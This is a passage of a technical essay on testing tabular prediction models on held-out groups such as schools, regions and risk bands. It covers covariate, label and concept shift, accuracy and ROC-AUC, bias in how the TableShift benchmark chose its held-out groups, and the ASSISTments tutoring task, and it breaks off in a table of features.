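# Testing models on held-out schools, institutions and risk bands: group splits of tabular data as a test of deployment robustness

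## Holding out a group instead of random rows: the basic ideas

A group split tests a predictive model on people or places that its training data did not cover. The data form a table with one row per record, a column for each feature (such as a student's grade level or a borrower's debt) and a column for the outcome to predict. Another column gives the row's group, such as a school, a hospital or a US state. The tester sets aside every row from one or more groups, trains the model on the rest, and scores it on the groups set aside. Researchers use the score to estimate how well the model would perform in a new place.

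Suppose a company has logs from forty schools that use its tutoring software. Each row is one attempt at a maths problem, and a model predicts whether the student will get it right. A forty-first school now buys the software. The company would usually test the model with a random split, shuffling all the rows, training on 80% of them and testing on the other 20%. Every school then has rows in both sets, so the test measures how well the model predicts further attempts at the same forty schools, but the forty-first school needs to know how well it predicts attempts at a school that was not in the training data.

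A model can score well on a random split yet fail at a school it has not seen. As an extreme case, take two schools of equal size, where students get 90% of problems right at the first and 10% at the second. A rule that uses only the school's name, predicting "right" for the first and "wrong" for the second, scores 90% on a random split but gives no prediction for a third school. Real models seldom rely on anything this crude, but a textbook or an unusual order of problem sets can identify a school almost as well as its name.

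Medical researchers encountered the same problem with repeated measurements from one patient. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, argued that the validation data should relate to the training data in the same way as the data in the intended use will. Little, in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, restated the reason, which is that a complex model can learn to identify the patient and infer the diagnosis from that, and a row-by-row split will not reveal it. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, point out that repeating the row-by-row split only makes the estimate of the wrong quantity more stable. They advise deciding what will be new at deployment (a record, a patient, a hospital) before choosing the split.

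The same choice determines the sample size. Baygin and colleagues count 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people as 30 independent units if the claim is about new people. Likewise, 50,000 attempts from ten withheld schools count as ten units if the claim is about new schools. The grouped splitters in scikit-learn's *Cross-validation* guide make it easy to split the data this way. They keep each group entirely in either the training set or the test set, and rotate the groups so that each is used for testing.

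A model may still work well in a new place. *Cross-Institutional Transfer Learning for Educational Models* (Gardner, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found that, at each of four US universities, the combined votes of models from other universities predicted dropout about as well as a locally trained model. The paper also cites an earlier model from a liberal arts college that flagged 85% of at-risk students there and between 61% and 84% at four partner institutions.

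### Rows, domains and the shift gap

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *WILDS*, a benchmark built mostly from images and text, set out the notation that Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, later carried over to tables. Each row is a triple (x, y, d): the features x, the outcome y, and the domain d, meaning the group the row comes from. Each domain has its own distribution of rows, P_d. The training data and the test data are both mixtures of these distributions, with different weights:

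P_train = Σ_d q_d(train) · P_d

P_test = Σ_d q_d(test) · P_d

The weight q_d is the share of rows that come from domain d. In a group split that withholds school C, the training set might have weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for schools A, B and C, and the test set would have weights 0, 0 and 1. The base rate, which is the share of rows with the positive outcome, also depends on the weights. If the positive outcome is a right answer, and students get 70% of problems right at A and 50% at B, the training set has a base rate of 60%.

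Testers then score one trained model twice. The in-distribution (ID) test uses unseen rows from the training domains, and the out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses rows from the withheld ones. The shift gap is the difference:

shift gap = OOD score − ID score

A model with 78% accuracy on new rows from A and B and 70% at C has a shift gap of −8 percentage points. (Koh and colleagues subtract the other way round, so their gaps are positive when the model does worse.)

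Koh and colleagues warn against attributing those eight points to the model never having seen school C, because the two scores come from different rows, and the rows from C may simply be harder to predict. They prefer to keep the test rows fixed and compare a model trained without the test group to one trained with some other rows from that group. On photographs of wheat fields, where the test group came from different continents than the original training images, the model trained with some images from the test group scored 63.3% and the model trained without them scored 49.6%. Most of us would attribute that 13.7-point difference to the shift.

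In other cases, the check shows that the shift did not cause the gap. Koh and colleagues also used records of pedestrian stops by New York police to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. Accuracy differed widely between places and racial groups. Training models specifically on the worst-served groups did not reduce the differences, so the cause was noisier data for those groups, not a lack of training rows. A plain shift gap does not distinguish the wheat case from the police case. Most studies of tables still report plain gaps, because the check needs many labelled rows from the group that is supposed to be new.

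### Three ways a new group can differ

A model with a single feature, whether the student got the previous problem right, shows what may have changed. Of 1,000 attempts at the training schools, 500 follow a right answer, and 400 of these are right. The other 500 follow a wrong answer, and 200 of these are right. The model therefore gives an 80% chance of a right answer after a right one and 40% after a wrong one. If it predicts the more likely outcome each time, it predicts "right" after a right answer and "wrong" after a wrong one, and it is correct on 400 + 300 = 700 attempts, or 70%.

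**Covariate shift** is a change in the distribution of the features, p(x), while the relation between features and outcome, p(y|x), stays the same. At the new school, only 200 of 1,000 attempts follow a right answer, but the chance of a right answer is still 80% after a right answer and 40% otherwise. The model is now correct 160 + 480 = 640 times, so its accuracy has dropped six points to 64%, even though the relation it learned still holds.

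**Label shift** is a change in the base rate, p(y). In the strict sense, the distribution of features within each outcome, p(x|y), stays the same. At the training schools, two-thirds of the right answers (400 of 600) and a quarter of the wrong ones (100 of 400) followed a right answer. Suppose a new school has the same fractions but 300 right answers and 700 wrong ones. Then 200 of the right answers and 175 of the wrong ones follow a right answer. The model correctly predicts those 200 right answers and the 525 wrong answers that follow a wrong one, so its accuracy rises to 72.5% even though the students do far worse.

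**Concept shift** is a change in p(y|x). Suppose the new school has set its software to give a harder problem after each right answer and an easier one after each wrong answer. Half the attempts still follow a right answer, but now 250 of those 500 are right, compared with 350 of the 500 that follow a wrong answer. The base rate is still 60%, but the model is correct on only 250 + 150 = 400 of the 1,000 attempts, and this 40% accuracy is worse than a coin toss.

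*Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) gives "population drift" as another name for covariate shift, and "prior probability shift" or "target shift" for label shift. Papers also differ on how much must stay fixed for a name to apply. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) uses a strict scheme in which concept shift requires an unchanged p(x), whereas TableShift applies each name to any change in the corresponding quantity and acknowledges that this is "a slight abuse of the terminology".

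When these terms are used loosely, the same shift can fit more than one of them. In the covariate example the base rate fell from 60% to 48%, so someone could also call it label shift. In the label-shift example the chance of success after a right answer fell from 80% to 53% (200 of 375), which looks like concept shift. A reader who sees that the base rate changed knows that the new group differs in this respect, but doesn't yet know why.

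Real groups usually differ in several ways at once. In *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026) trained and tested on heart patients from different recruiting cohorts, and they say they cannot verify whether p(y|x) is the same for American and European patients. Cross-validation on the training groups cannot verify this either, because every fold comes from those groups.

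*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined when the two groups do not cover the same feature values. For example, if all forty training schools are primary schools and the held-out school teaches sixteen-year-olds, the training schools have no value of p(y|x) at age sixteen to compare with the held-out school's.

### Two meanings of "subpopulation shift"

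Other terms describe which groups appear in the training and test data. Koh and colleagues use "subpopulation shift", a term that also has another use, to mean that the test contains only groups that were in training, but in different proportions. For example, a model faces subpopulation shift if 90% of its training rows come from school A and 10% from school B, and it is then used where the two schools have equal shares. If none of the test groups were in training, they call the problem "domain generalization". They also allow for hybrids of the two, since a group may be present in training but very rare.

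Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, put both under one heading. They describe each input as core features, which carry the information about the outcome, plus attributes such as a hospital or an image background, and they distinguish four basic kinds of subpopulation shift:

- Spurious correlation: an attribute goes together with the outcome in training but not in the test.
- Attribute imbalance: some attributes are much rarer than others in training.
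- Class imbalance: some outcomes are much rarer than others in training.
- Attribute generalization: some attributes never occur in training and do occur in the test.

Yang and colleagues count a withheld school as subpopulation shift because it is a case of attribute generalization, but Koh and colleagues do not. TableShift uses the term in the broader sense at least once, calling a test on withheld types of college "a form of subpopulation shift". Most cases in the following sections involve withheld groups, whatever name is used for the shift.

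### What the scores measure

Accuracy is the share of rows that the model classifies correctly. To compute it, somebody must turn the model's probabilities into yes-or-no answers with a threshold, often 0.5. Write π for the base rate, s for the share of positive rows the model gets right and c for the share of negative rows it gets right. Then

accuracy = π · s + (1 − π) · c

Accuracy depends on the base rate, π. If s and c stay fixed while π changes, accuracy rises when the kind of row the model handles better becomes more common, and falls when it becomes rarer. The tutoring model has s = 2/3 and c = 3/4, so its accuracy rose at a school with more wrong answers. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, conclude that comparing accuracies directly across samples with different base rates is generally not meaningful. Other scores that depend on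 a threshold have the same problem. Langseth and colleagues found that the F1 score, which balances missed positives against false alarms, substantially overstated the gains of one classifier over another when the split changed the base rate.

ROC-AUC avoids the threshold. It is the probability that the model ranks a random positive row above a random negative one, with ties counted as half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because it compares positives with negatives and ignores how many there are of each, strict label shift leaves it alone. Other shifts do not, as the tutoring example shows:

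| School | Base rate | Accuracy | ROC-AUC | Accuracy of always answering "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training schools | 60% | 70% | 0.71 | 60% |
| Covariate shift | 48% | 64% | 0.63 | 48% |
| Label shift | 30% | 72.5% | 0.71 | 30% |
| Concept shift | 60% | 40% | 0.40 | 60% |

ROC-AUC does not measure whether a model's predicted probabilities are accurate. A model is calibrated if, among the rows to which it gives a 40% chance, 40% turn out positive. Under covariate shift the tutoring model stays calibrated. Under label shift it predicts 80% where the true rate is 53%, and 40% where the true rate is 16%, yet its ROC-AUC does not change. Calibration alone is not enough either. Flores and colleagues give the example of a forecast that assigns everyone the average rate, which is perfectly calibrated but useless for making decisions.

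If the shift is strict label shift and the new base rate is known, Bayes' rule corrects the probabilities. The corrected odds are the model's odds multiplied by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. For the tutoring model, that ratio is (0.3/0.7) ÷ (0.6/0.4), or about 0.29. An 80% chance is odds of 4, which the correction reduces to 1.14, or 53% again.

*Cross-Course Generalizability of SRL-Aligned Predictive Models Using Digital Learning Traces* (Schwerter, Sabel and colleagues, 2026) tested models that predict which students will fail or nearly fail the exam in three computer science courses at two German universities. The at-risk shares were 62% and 56% in the two courses at the first university and 14% at the second. Models moved between universities with the threshold unchanged often gave nearly everyone the same label. Resetting the threshold to suit the new course's at-risk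 share restored much of the lost performance, but no university knows that share at the start of term. The ROC-AUC was the same under both thresholds because it doesn't depend on the threshold. The models also overestimated risk at the second university, even after a standard recalibration.

The last of the common scores is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy the model gets on any single group. If 900 test rows come from a school where the model scores 80% and 100 come from a school where it scores 50%, average accuracy is 77% and worst-group accuracy is 50%. On a real set of online comments, Koh and colleagues report 92.2% accuracy on average and 56.0% for the worst demographic group.

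### The constant predictor

The last column of the table belongs to a rule that gives every row the same answer. Its accuracy is easy to derive. A rule that always answers "positive" gets every positive row right and every negative row wrong, so s = 1 and c = 0, and the formula above reduces to

accuracy = π

A rule that always predicts "positive" has accuracy π, so its shift gap is π_test − π_train. A rule that always predicts "negative" has accuracy 1 − π, so its gap has the same size and the opposite sign. Either way, accuracy changes by exactly as much as the base rate. In the figures from Schwerter and colleagues, predicting that nobody is at risk would be 44% accurate in the logic course at the first university and 86% accurate in the one at the second, a gain of 42 points from a rule that uses no information about the students.

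The rule gives a yardstick for other models. Under strict label shift, a model with a fixed threshold keeps its s and c, so subtracting one accuracy from the other leaves

shift gap = (π_test − π_train) · (s − c)

Since s and c both lie between 0 and 1, the gap can never be larger in size than the change in the base rate, and only a constant predictor reaches that limit. Suppose the share of right answers falls by 20 points at a withheld school. If a model's accuracy falls by 35 points, strict label shift cannot fully explain the drop, sampling noise aside. If accuracy falls by 20 points, a rule that always predicts "right" would have lost just as much, so the drop alone is no evidence that students at the new school learn differently.

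## How the held-out group is chosen: the TableShift benchmark

Gardner and colleagues built TableShift, a benchmark of 15 fixed tasks on which researchers compare methods. It made group splits a common test for models of tabular data. Each task is a yes-or-no prediction with a grouping variable and one or more withheld groups. Later papers have reused many of its datasets, so the choice of groups affects much of what researchers now report about how models perform on new schools, hospitals and states.

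Gardner and colleagues required each dataset in the benchmark to be public and real (not simulated), with at least 1,000 rows, three or more features and a mix of feature types. They also admitted a task only if two strong standard models, XGBoost and LightGBM, showed a statistically significant difference between ID and OOD accuracy. Both models add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The researchers tuned each model by trying 100 settings and keeping the one that was most accurate on validation rows.

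### The fifteen tasks

The table gives the published accuracy gap, in percentage points, for whichever of the two tuned programs had the better validation accuracy. The last column, calculated from the published base rates, shows the gap for a predictor that always gives the more common answer in the training domains.

| Task and outcome | Grouping variable: withheld group | Gap | Standard error | Constant predictor's gap |
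|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments: next answer correct | School: ten schools | −34.49 | 1.1 | −25.8 |
| HELOC: repayment of a home equity credit line | Third-party risk estimate: one side of a cut at 63 | −22.58 | 2.9 | −31.4 |
| Public Health Insurance: has coverage | Disability: people with disabilities | −14.46 | 0.1 | −41.2 |
| College Scorecard: low completion rate | Institution type: a mixed set of types | −11.16 | 1.0 | −18.4 |
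| ICU Mortality: dies in hospital | Insurance: Medicare and Medicaid | −6.30 | 0.8 | −3.9 |
| Sepsis: onset within 6 hours | Time in intensive care: over 47 hours | −6.05 | 0.1 | −6.3 |
| Hospital Readmission: within 30 days | Admission source: emergency room | −5.94 | 0.2 | −7.8 |
| Childhood Lead: high blood lead | Poverty: lowest income band | −5.12 | 0.5 | −5.1 |
| Diabetes: has a diagnosis | Race: all but white non-Hispanic | −4.48 | 0.1 | −4.7 |
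| Hypertension: has a diagnosis | Body mass index: overweight or obese | −4.36 | 0.3 | −18.2 |
| ICU Length of Stay: over 3 days | Insurance: Medicare | −3.39 | 1.5 | −5.8 |
| Voting: voted for president | Region: the South | −2.58 | 1.6 | −5.0 |
| Food Stamps: received them | Region: East South Central | −2.39 | 0.2 | −2.9 |
| Unemployment: is unemployed | Education: no high school diploma | −1.28 | 0.1 | −1.8 |
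| Income: earns $56,000 or more | Region: New England | −1.25 | 0.2 | −7.7 |

The Voting gap is 1.6 standard errors from zero, so by the usual test it does not meet the benchmark's requirement of statistical significance.

The standard errors are calculated from the number of test rows, not the number of held-out groups. For Voting, 520 ID test rows at 88.1% accuracy and 2,772 OOD test rows at 85.5% give a standard error of 1.6 points for the gap, using the ordinary formula for two proportions. For Food Stamps the standard error is 0.2 points, so the gap for East South Central is precise. But only that region was withheld, so the result is almost no guide to the gap in another region. *LimiX* (2025), which reuses ten of the datasets, lists one withheld domain each for Voting, Food Stamps and Hospital Readmission, and ten for ASSISTments.

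Each dataset is divided into five parts. In Food Stamps, the nine training regions supply 629,018 rows for training, 78,627 for validation and 78,628 for the ID test (an 80/10/10 split). The withheld region supplies 5,431 rows for OOD validation and 48,878 for the OOD test. Gardner and colleagues tuned every model on the ID validation rows only, because they assume that nobody has data from the new group in advance. The software package, mlfoundations' *TableShift* (2023), also lets users load a dataset without the group split, so they can compare the group split with a random one.

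### The selection procedure

Some datasets have an obvious grouping variable, and others have several or none. An appendix to the paper describes how Gardner and colleagues settled on a split:

1. They began with any split already known to match a real situation and likely to produce a gap. If tuned XGBoost and LightGBM showed a gap of at least 1 point, they kept it.
2. For the remaining tasks, they searched the literature for a variable that was likely to shift in real use.
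3. They withheld each value of that variable in turn, trained on all the others, and tested on the withheld one.
4. They chose the value or values with the largest gap.
5. They repeated the process until they had a split that was both realistic and produced a gap.

The TableShift paper gives Food Stamps as an example of a task with no obvious held-out group, since any region would be as plausible as any other. For Hospital Readmission, it reports that the emergency room was chosen after a sweep over various values.

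The sepsis task is an example of what the selection procedure discards. The patients came from two hospitals, so the natural test is whether a model trained at one works at the other. Gardner and colleagues tried that split and found no gap for the tuned trees. They then split the patients by time spent in intensive care, cutting at the 80th percentile, and found a gap of 6 points. The benchmark includes only the split by time in intensive care.

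### What this does to the gaps

TableShift therefore cannot be used to estimate how often models fail on new groups. Models do worse on the held-out group in all fifteen tasks, but tasks without a gap were excluded. A hospital that wants to know how likely a model trained elsewhere is to work on its own patients would learn more from the discarded sepsis split than from the one that replaced it.

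The sizes are biased too. Suppose a survey has ten regions, and a model in truth does exactly as well in a new region as in the old ones. Sampling noise will still give each region a measured gap, say with a standard error of 2 points. If the ten errors are independent and normally distributed, the average measured gap is zero, but the expected largest drop among k regions is

expected largest drop = standard error × m_k

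where m_k is the expected maximum of k standard normal draws. This is 0.56 for two groups, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. With ten regions the expected largest drop is 2 × 1.54, or about 3 points, even though there is nothing to find. In 97% of such surveys the worst region would clear a 1-point bar, and in 22% its drop would pass a conventional 5% significance test.

Noise is only part of the bias, and in large datasets it is the smaller part. Suppose that the true gaps differ between regions, with a mean of −2 points and a standard deviation of 3, and that the standard error is still 2. The measured gaps then have a standard deviation of √(9 + 4), or 3.6, so the expected measured gap of the worst-looking region is −2 − 1.54 × 3.6, or about −7.5. Its true gap is about −5.8 on average. So 1.7 points of the published figure would be noise, and another 3.8 would be a real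 difference from the average region, included because the tester picked the region that looked worst.

For Food Stamps, with ten regions and a standard error of 0.2, noise would add only about 0.3 points to a gap of 2.39. The Voting result is less certain. If the South was the worst of five regions in a sweep, noise alone could produce a drop of up to about 1.9 points, compared with the published 2.58. Hospital Readmission is the only task that Gardner and colleagues say went through the sweep, so these corrections apply only if Food Stamps and Voting did too.

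If a sweep selects the group with the largest gap and that gap is small, the gaps for the other groups must be small too. If New England was the worst region for predicting income, the tuned trees lost no more than about 1.25 points in any region. That would be good news for anyone who wants to use an income model in a new part of the United States.

Choosing groups by accuracy also favours shifts that make the more common training answer less common. The last column of the table shows that the constant predictor, which always gives that answer, loses accuracy in all fifteen tasks. If the groups had been picked without regard to accuracy, the base rate should have moved the other way in some tasks. The pattern is surely partly due to several splits withholding disadvantaged people, among whom an outcome such as high blood lead is more common, but a search for the largest accuracy drop would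 also tend to select groups like these. In all the tasks except ASSISTments and ICU Mortality, the tuned trees lost no more accuracy than the constant predictor, to within rounding, so strict label shift could in principle account for the whole gap. A search for the largest drop in ROC-AUC might well have picked different groups.

### Why choose hard groups, and what would correct the bias

The procedure suits Gardner and colleagues' purpose, which was to compare 19 methods, several of them designed to close shift gaps, on a "challenging" set of tasks. Comparing methods for closing a gap requires tasks that have one. They also warn that their conclusions extend only to shifts similar to those in the benchmark. Gardner's 2024 doctoral dissertation, *Toward Robust, Reliable, and Generalizable Models for Tabular Data*, kept the requirement of a significant gap unchanged.

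The way the held-out groups were chosen also biases comparisons between methods. The sweep searched for groups on which XGBoost and LightGBM did badly, which gives other kinds of model an advantage on those groups. No other method consistently beat the standard tree programs even with this advantage, which makes the trees' performance more impressive.

One remedy is to choose the group on one sample and measure the gap on another. With TableShift's existing data, a tester could rank regions on the OOD validation rows and report the gap from the untouched OOD test rows. The 5,431 validation rows in Food Stamps are enough to estimate a region's accuracy with a standard error of about half a point, which is precise enough for ranking. The ID accuracy would need fresh rows as well. In the example with real differences, this would lower the expected gap from 7.5 points to 5.8. It would stay above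 2 because the chosen region really is worse than most.

To show how models perform in a typical new region, the tester has to report the results for every region, or at least their average and spread. This takes little extra work after a sweep, since the models already exist. The worst case is also worth reporting if it is labelled. WILDS typically scores models by their worst performance over the test domains, and a reader who knows this will not mistake the score for an average. However, a worst case over many small domains is affected by noise, as described above.

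### When a split stands for a real deployment

A gap is useful to a future user only if someone could plausibly have the training rows but not the withheld ones. For ASSISTments, that would be the company that runs the tutoring software when a new school signs up. For the regional splits, it would be researchers whose model, built in a local study, is later used elsewhere. TableShift's web page *Benchmark Datasets* compares the Voting split to polling during US primaries, when pollsters have data from some states and want to predict others.

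Several other splits imitate gaps in data collection. Medical studies have recruited too few non-white participants, disabled people may be unable to answer some kinds of survey, and poor families are less likely to turn up for blood tests. Gardner and colleagues withhold each of these groups entirely from training. That exaggerates the problem, since real studies usually include a few people from the group, and even a few hundred labelled rows might help a model a good deal.

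The Hospital Readmission split is harder to defend. It holds out emergency room admissions, which make up 57% of the dataset's rows, so it imitates a hospital that builds a model without any patients from its main route of admission. Gardner and colleagues suggest that a new admission source might be added later, or that data on emergency patients might be impossible to collect. The first explanation is plausible for a rare source, but hardly for the emergency room. The College Scorecard split withholds several types of institution, including seminaries, art schools and large master's universities, and it is hard to think of anyone who would have data on every college except these. The paper lists six withheld types, but the project's web page lists eight.

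It also matters whether the held-out groups are a sample from a larger set of groups. A tester who withholds ten schools chosen at random can estimate the gap at an eleventh, with an error bar. Disability status has only two values in this benchmark, so the 14-point gap describes people with disabilities in one survey and cannot be used to predict the gap for some other group that a survey has missed.

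### Whether the grouping variable should stay among the features

The grouping variable in the Diabetes task is race, which Gardner and colleagues also list among the questions they use as predictors. In their description of the task, they do not say whether they removed the race column before training. Removing the grouping column can change the result, and the effect depends on the kind of variable.

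Suppose a category such as school or race is coded as one yes-or-no column per value. The column for a withheld school is "no" in every training row, so a decision tree never splits on it, and predictions for the new school depend only on the other features. A neural network is less predictable because training may leave the weight on that column near its random starting value, and the weight then affects predictions for the first time at the new school. The columns for the training schools also harm predictions there, because a model that relies on them is less likely to learn from features that would carry over.

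Numeric features behave differently. If all the training borrowers have a risk estimate on one side of 63, a tree can only split the estimate on that side, so it treats every held-out borrower like the training borrowers closest to 63. A linear model continues its trend past 63, which may give better or much worse predictions.

A sensible rule is to keep the grouping variable if its values mean the same thing in the new group, and to drop it if they only name the group. A lender will have the risk estimate for a new customer, so removing it would test a weaker model than the one the lender would use. A school's identity number only names the school, so it should be dropped. For race, neither choice is obviously right, and the tester should probably report results with and without it.

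### How later benchmarks choose their groups

Many later papers reuse TableShift's choices of held-out groups. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested nine tabular foundation models, which are trained in advance on many tables and can then make predictions for a new one. It used three TableShift tasks, HELOC, Voting and Childhood Lead. All nine models did worse on the held-out groups, with gaps from 0.003 to 0.060, and the paper concludes that such models "degrade systematically under distribution shift". The result shows that gaps first found with trees also occur in a newer kind of model. It cannot support a general claim about shift, because TableShift admitted only tasks with a gap.

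Published criticism of TableShift has mostly concerned matters other than how its held-out groups are chosen. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) calls it a notable effort but objects that it compares deep learning architectures and generic robustness methods without examining how each model family's built-in assumptions affect the outcome. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, argue that early benchmarks implicitly focused on covariate shift, and that findings about methods may not hold when p(y|x) changes. This matters for the choice of groups because a tester can't tell from a performance gap alone which kind of shift the benchmark is testing.

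Some newer work also selects for shift, but it looks at the features instead of a model's errors. *Distribution Shift Aware Neural Tabular Learning* (2025) split each candidate dataset 80/20 along each feature in turn, applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test (which compares two distributions) at the 95% level, and excluded any dataset where no feature showed a shift. This avoids picking groups on which a particular model fails, but a dataset can easily pass by chance, since twenty independent tests on data with no shift would flag at least one feature 64% of the time.

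*When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a paper on detecting harmful shift in tabular foundation models, instead states a criterion for splitting each dataset. Its splits include a different hospital, emergency versus elective admissions, holders of graduate degrees, a pair of US states, and bank records from before and after the Lehman collapse in September 2008. In many cases the OOD rows are the test set that the dataset's designers supplied. Readers can judge each criterion on its merits, but someone may still have looked at the performance gaps before choosing it.

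*ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for trajectory prediction, uses a stricter scheme that separates two decisions TableShift's sweep combines. One function describes each scenario along some axis of variation, and another chooses which tail of that axis to withhold, using only the descriptions and the full collection of scenarios. Researchers can replace either function independently, and neither depends on model performance. Designers of a tabular benchmark could likewise write down the grouping variable and the rule for withholding groups before training any models, and they would then have to publish the splits that showed no gap.

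## New schools: predicting answers in the ASSISTments tutoring system

ASSISTments is a free tutoring website for students in grades 3 to 12. Students work through problems on topics such as rounding or proportions and can ask for hints. By 2020, about 60,000 students had solved more than 12 million problems. Gardner and colleagues used a log of this work to build the TableShift task with the largest gap. In this task, a model predicts whether a student will answer a problem correctly.

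The log covers the school year 2012–13. TableShift's features include estimates of each student's boredom, confusion, frustration and concentration. EduData's *ASSISTments2012-2013 Data Analysis* lists all four in this log, but the 2009–10 ASSISTments log, which is also popular with researchers, lacks them. The 2012–13 log has 6.12 million rows from 46,674 students, and TableShift keeps 2,667,776 of those rows. About 2.71 million rows have a label for the skill that the problem practises, so TableShift probably drops the unlabelled rows, which make up more than half of the log.

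Each row covers everything a student did on one problem, including any hints and later attempts, although Gardner and colleagues describe a row as a single submission.

Gardner and colleagues trained on about 700 schools and withheld ten. The number of training schools is probably nearer 650, because EduData lists only 662 distinct values in the school column. The training schools supply 2,132,526 rows for training and 266,566 for the ID test. The ten withheld schools supply 1,906 rows for the OOD test and 212 for validation.

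### A drop of 36 points

CatBoost, another program that adds up small decision trees, had the best ID accuracy of the eleven methods that Gardner and colleagues tested on this task, but its accuracy fell from 94.3% in the training schools to 58.4% in the withheld ones. The table compares it with four other programs, including FT-Transformer and TabTransformer, which are neural networks designed for tabular data. The last two rows are calculated from the base rates. Students got 69.5% of problems right in the training schools and 43.7% in the withheld ones.

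| Method | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 94.3% | 58.4% | −35.9 |
| FT-Transformer | 93.9% | 59.2% | −34.7 |
| LightGBM | 93.6% | 59.1% | −34.5 |
| XGBoost | 93.0% | 59.1% | −33.9 |
| TabTransformer | 93.0% | 55.1% | −37.9 |
| Always "right" | 69.5% | 43.7% | −25.8 |
| Always "wrong" | 30.5% | 56.3% | +25.8 |

In the withheld schools, the best model beats a rule that always predicts "wrong" by only three points. The published 95% interval for CatBoost's accuracy, 56.2% to 60.7%, includes the rule's 56.3%. The comparison is a little unfair because nobody could know before a new school joined that "wrong" would be the better constant prediction. A company relying on data from its old schools would always predict "right", and CatBoost beats that rule by almost 15 points. Even so, 58% accuracy on a yes-or-no question is too low for most buyers.

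It is tempting to blame the change in the base rate. Gardner and colleagues found that ID accuracy and the change in base rate together account for 99% of the variation in OOD accuracy across their benchmark, and ASSISTments is among the four tasks where the base rate changed most. But strict label shift can explain very little of this particular drop. If s and c are again the shares of right and wrong answers that the model predicts correctly, CatBoost's ID accuracy means that

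0.695 · s + 0.305 · c = 0.943

Strict label shift leaves s and c alone. Of all the pairs that satisfy the equation, s = 1 and c = 0.813 give the lowest accuracy in the withheld schools:

0.437 · 1 + 0.563 · 0.813 = 0.895

So a model this good in the training schools should have scored at least 89.5% in the new ones. Label shift accounts for at most 5 of the 36 points, and the other 31 must have another cause.

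The result may mean that models of student performance do not work in schools absent from their training data. That would be surprising, because some dropout models have transferred well between universities. This interpretation needs to be checked against which schools Gardner and colleagues withheld and which inputs the models used.

### Ten very small schools

The ten withheld schools have 2,118 rows in total, about 212 each, while the average training school has about 4,100. The average student in the dataset accounts for at least 57 rows, so 37 average students would produce about as much data as all ten schools together. A class of twenty that tried the software for one lesson and did ten problems each would produce 200 rows. Some of these "schools" may well be just a teacher testing the website once or twice, and a model's accuracy on them could be a poor guide to its accuracy in a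 school that adopts the software.

The ten schools are also unlikely to be a random sample. Suppose the share of right answers varies between schools with a standard deviation of 15 points, which seems high. The average over ten random schools of equal size would then have a standard deviation of 15/√10, or 4.7 points. The actual average is 25.8 points below that of the training schools, more than five times that. Perhaps small schools do worse in general, or perhaps one unusual school supplies most of the rows. Gardner and colleagues do not explain why they withheld these ten. For other tasks, they describe searching for the largest accuracy drop, and a similar search here would tend to find small schools, which have the noisiest scores.

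### How uncertain the gap is

The published standard error of 1.1 points is correct only if the 1,906 test rows are independent, and they are not. Students at the same school share teachers, assignments and habits, so a model that is wrong about one of them is more likely to be wrong about the others.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. Score each of the n test rows 1 if the model's prediction is correct and 0 if not, and let v be the variance of these scores. Suppose every school has m rows, and let ρ (the intraclass correlation) be the correlation between the scores of two rows from the same school. The variance of the sum of all scores has n terms equal to v, one per row, and n(m − 1) terms equal to ρv, one for each ordered pair of rows that share a school. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the accuracy:

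variance = (v / n) · (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ, called the **design effect**, is the ratio of the variance to what it would be if the rows were independent. Here m is about 191, so even a small ρ increases the variance a lot. The table uses LightGBM's OOD accuracy of 59.1%, so v = 0.242. The uncertainty in the ID score is small enough to ignore.

| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent rows | Standard error of the average gap | Standard error for one new school |
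|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1,906 | 1.1 points | 1.1 points |
| 0.01 | 2.9 | 658 | 1.9 points | 5.3 points |
| 0.05 | 10.5 | 182 | 3.6 points | 11.6 points |
| 0.10 | 20.0 | 95 | 5.0 points | 16.3 points |
| 0.20 | 38.9 | 49 | 7.0 points | 23.1 points |

The last column is the relevant one for a new customer. The variance between schools, ρv, does not shrink as the tester collects more rows, so it has to be added to the variance of the average. At ρ = 0.05, the standard error for one new school is about ten times the published figure. With only ten schools, a 95% interval extends about 2.26 standard errors either way instead of the usual 1.96, so the interval for the loss at the next school runs from 8 to 61 points.

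These values of ρ are assumptions. The accuracies for each of the ten schools would be enough to estimate ρ roughly. They would also show whether the schools are similar in size. If they are not, the formula understates the standard error, and m should be the sum of the squared school sizes divided by n. If one school had 1,000 of the 1,906 rows and the other nine had about 100 each, m would be 573 instead of 191, and at ρ = 0.05 the standard error of the average gap would rise from 3.6 points to 6.1.

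The gap remains despite these caveats. A 95% interval around 34.5 points would include zero only if ρ were about 0.96, meaning that the model is right about nearly everyone at some schools and wrong about nearly everyone at others. Ten schools are too few to estimate the typical drop precisely, but the model clearly performed worse at these ten.

### Columns that give away the answer

CatBoost's 94.3% accuracy on the ID test rows is as suspect as the 58.4%. A rule that always answers "right" is wrong on 30.5% of these rows, while CatBoost is wrong on 5.7%, about a fifth as many. Children guess, slip and mistype, so it is hard to believe that any model could predict their answers this well in advance.

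The models did not have to predict a student's answer before the student gave it. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, loaded the task through TableShift's software and listed its 15 features. The table sorts these features by when their values would become available to a tutoring program.

| When the value is known | Features |
|---|---|
| Before the student answers | Skill; problem type; tutoring or test mode; position of the assignment on the class page; type of problem set |
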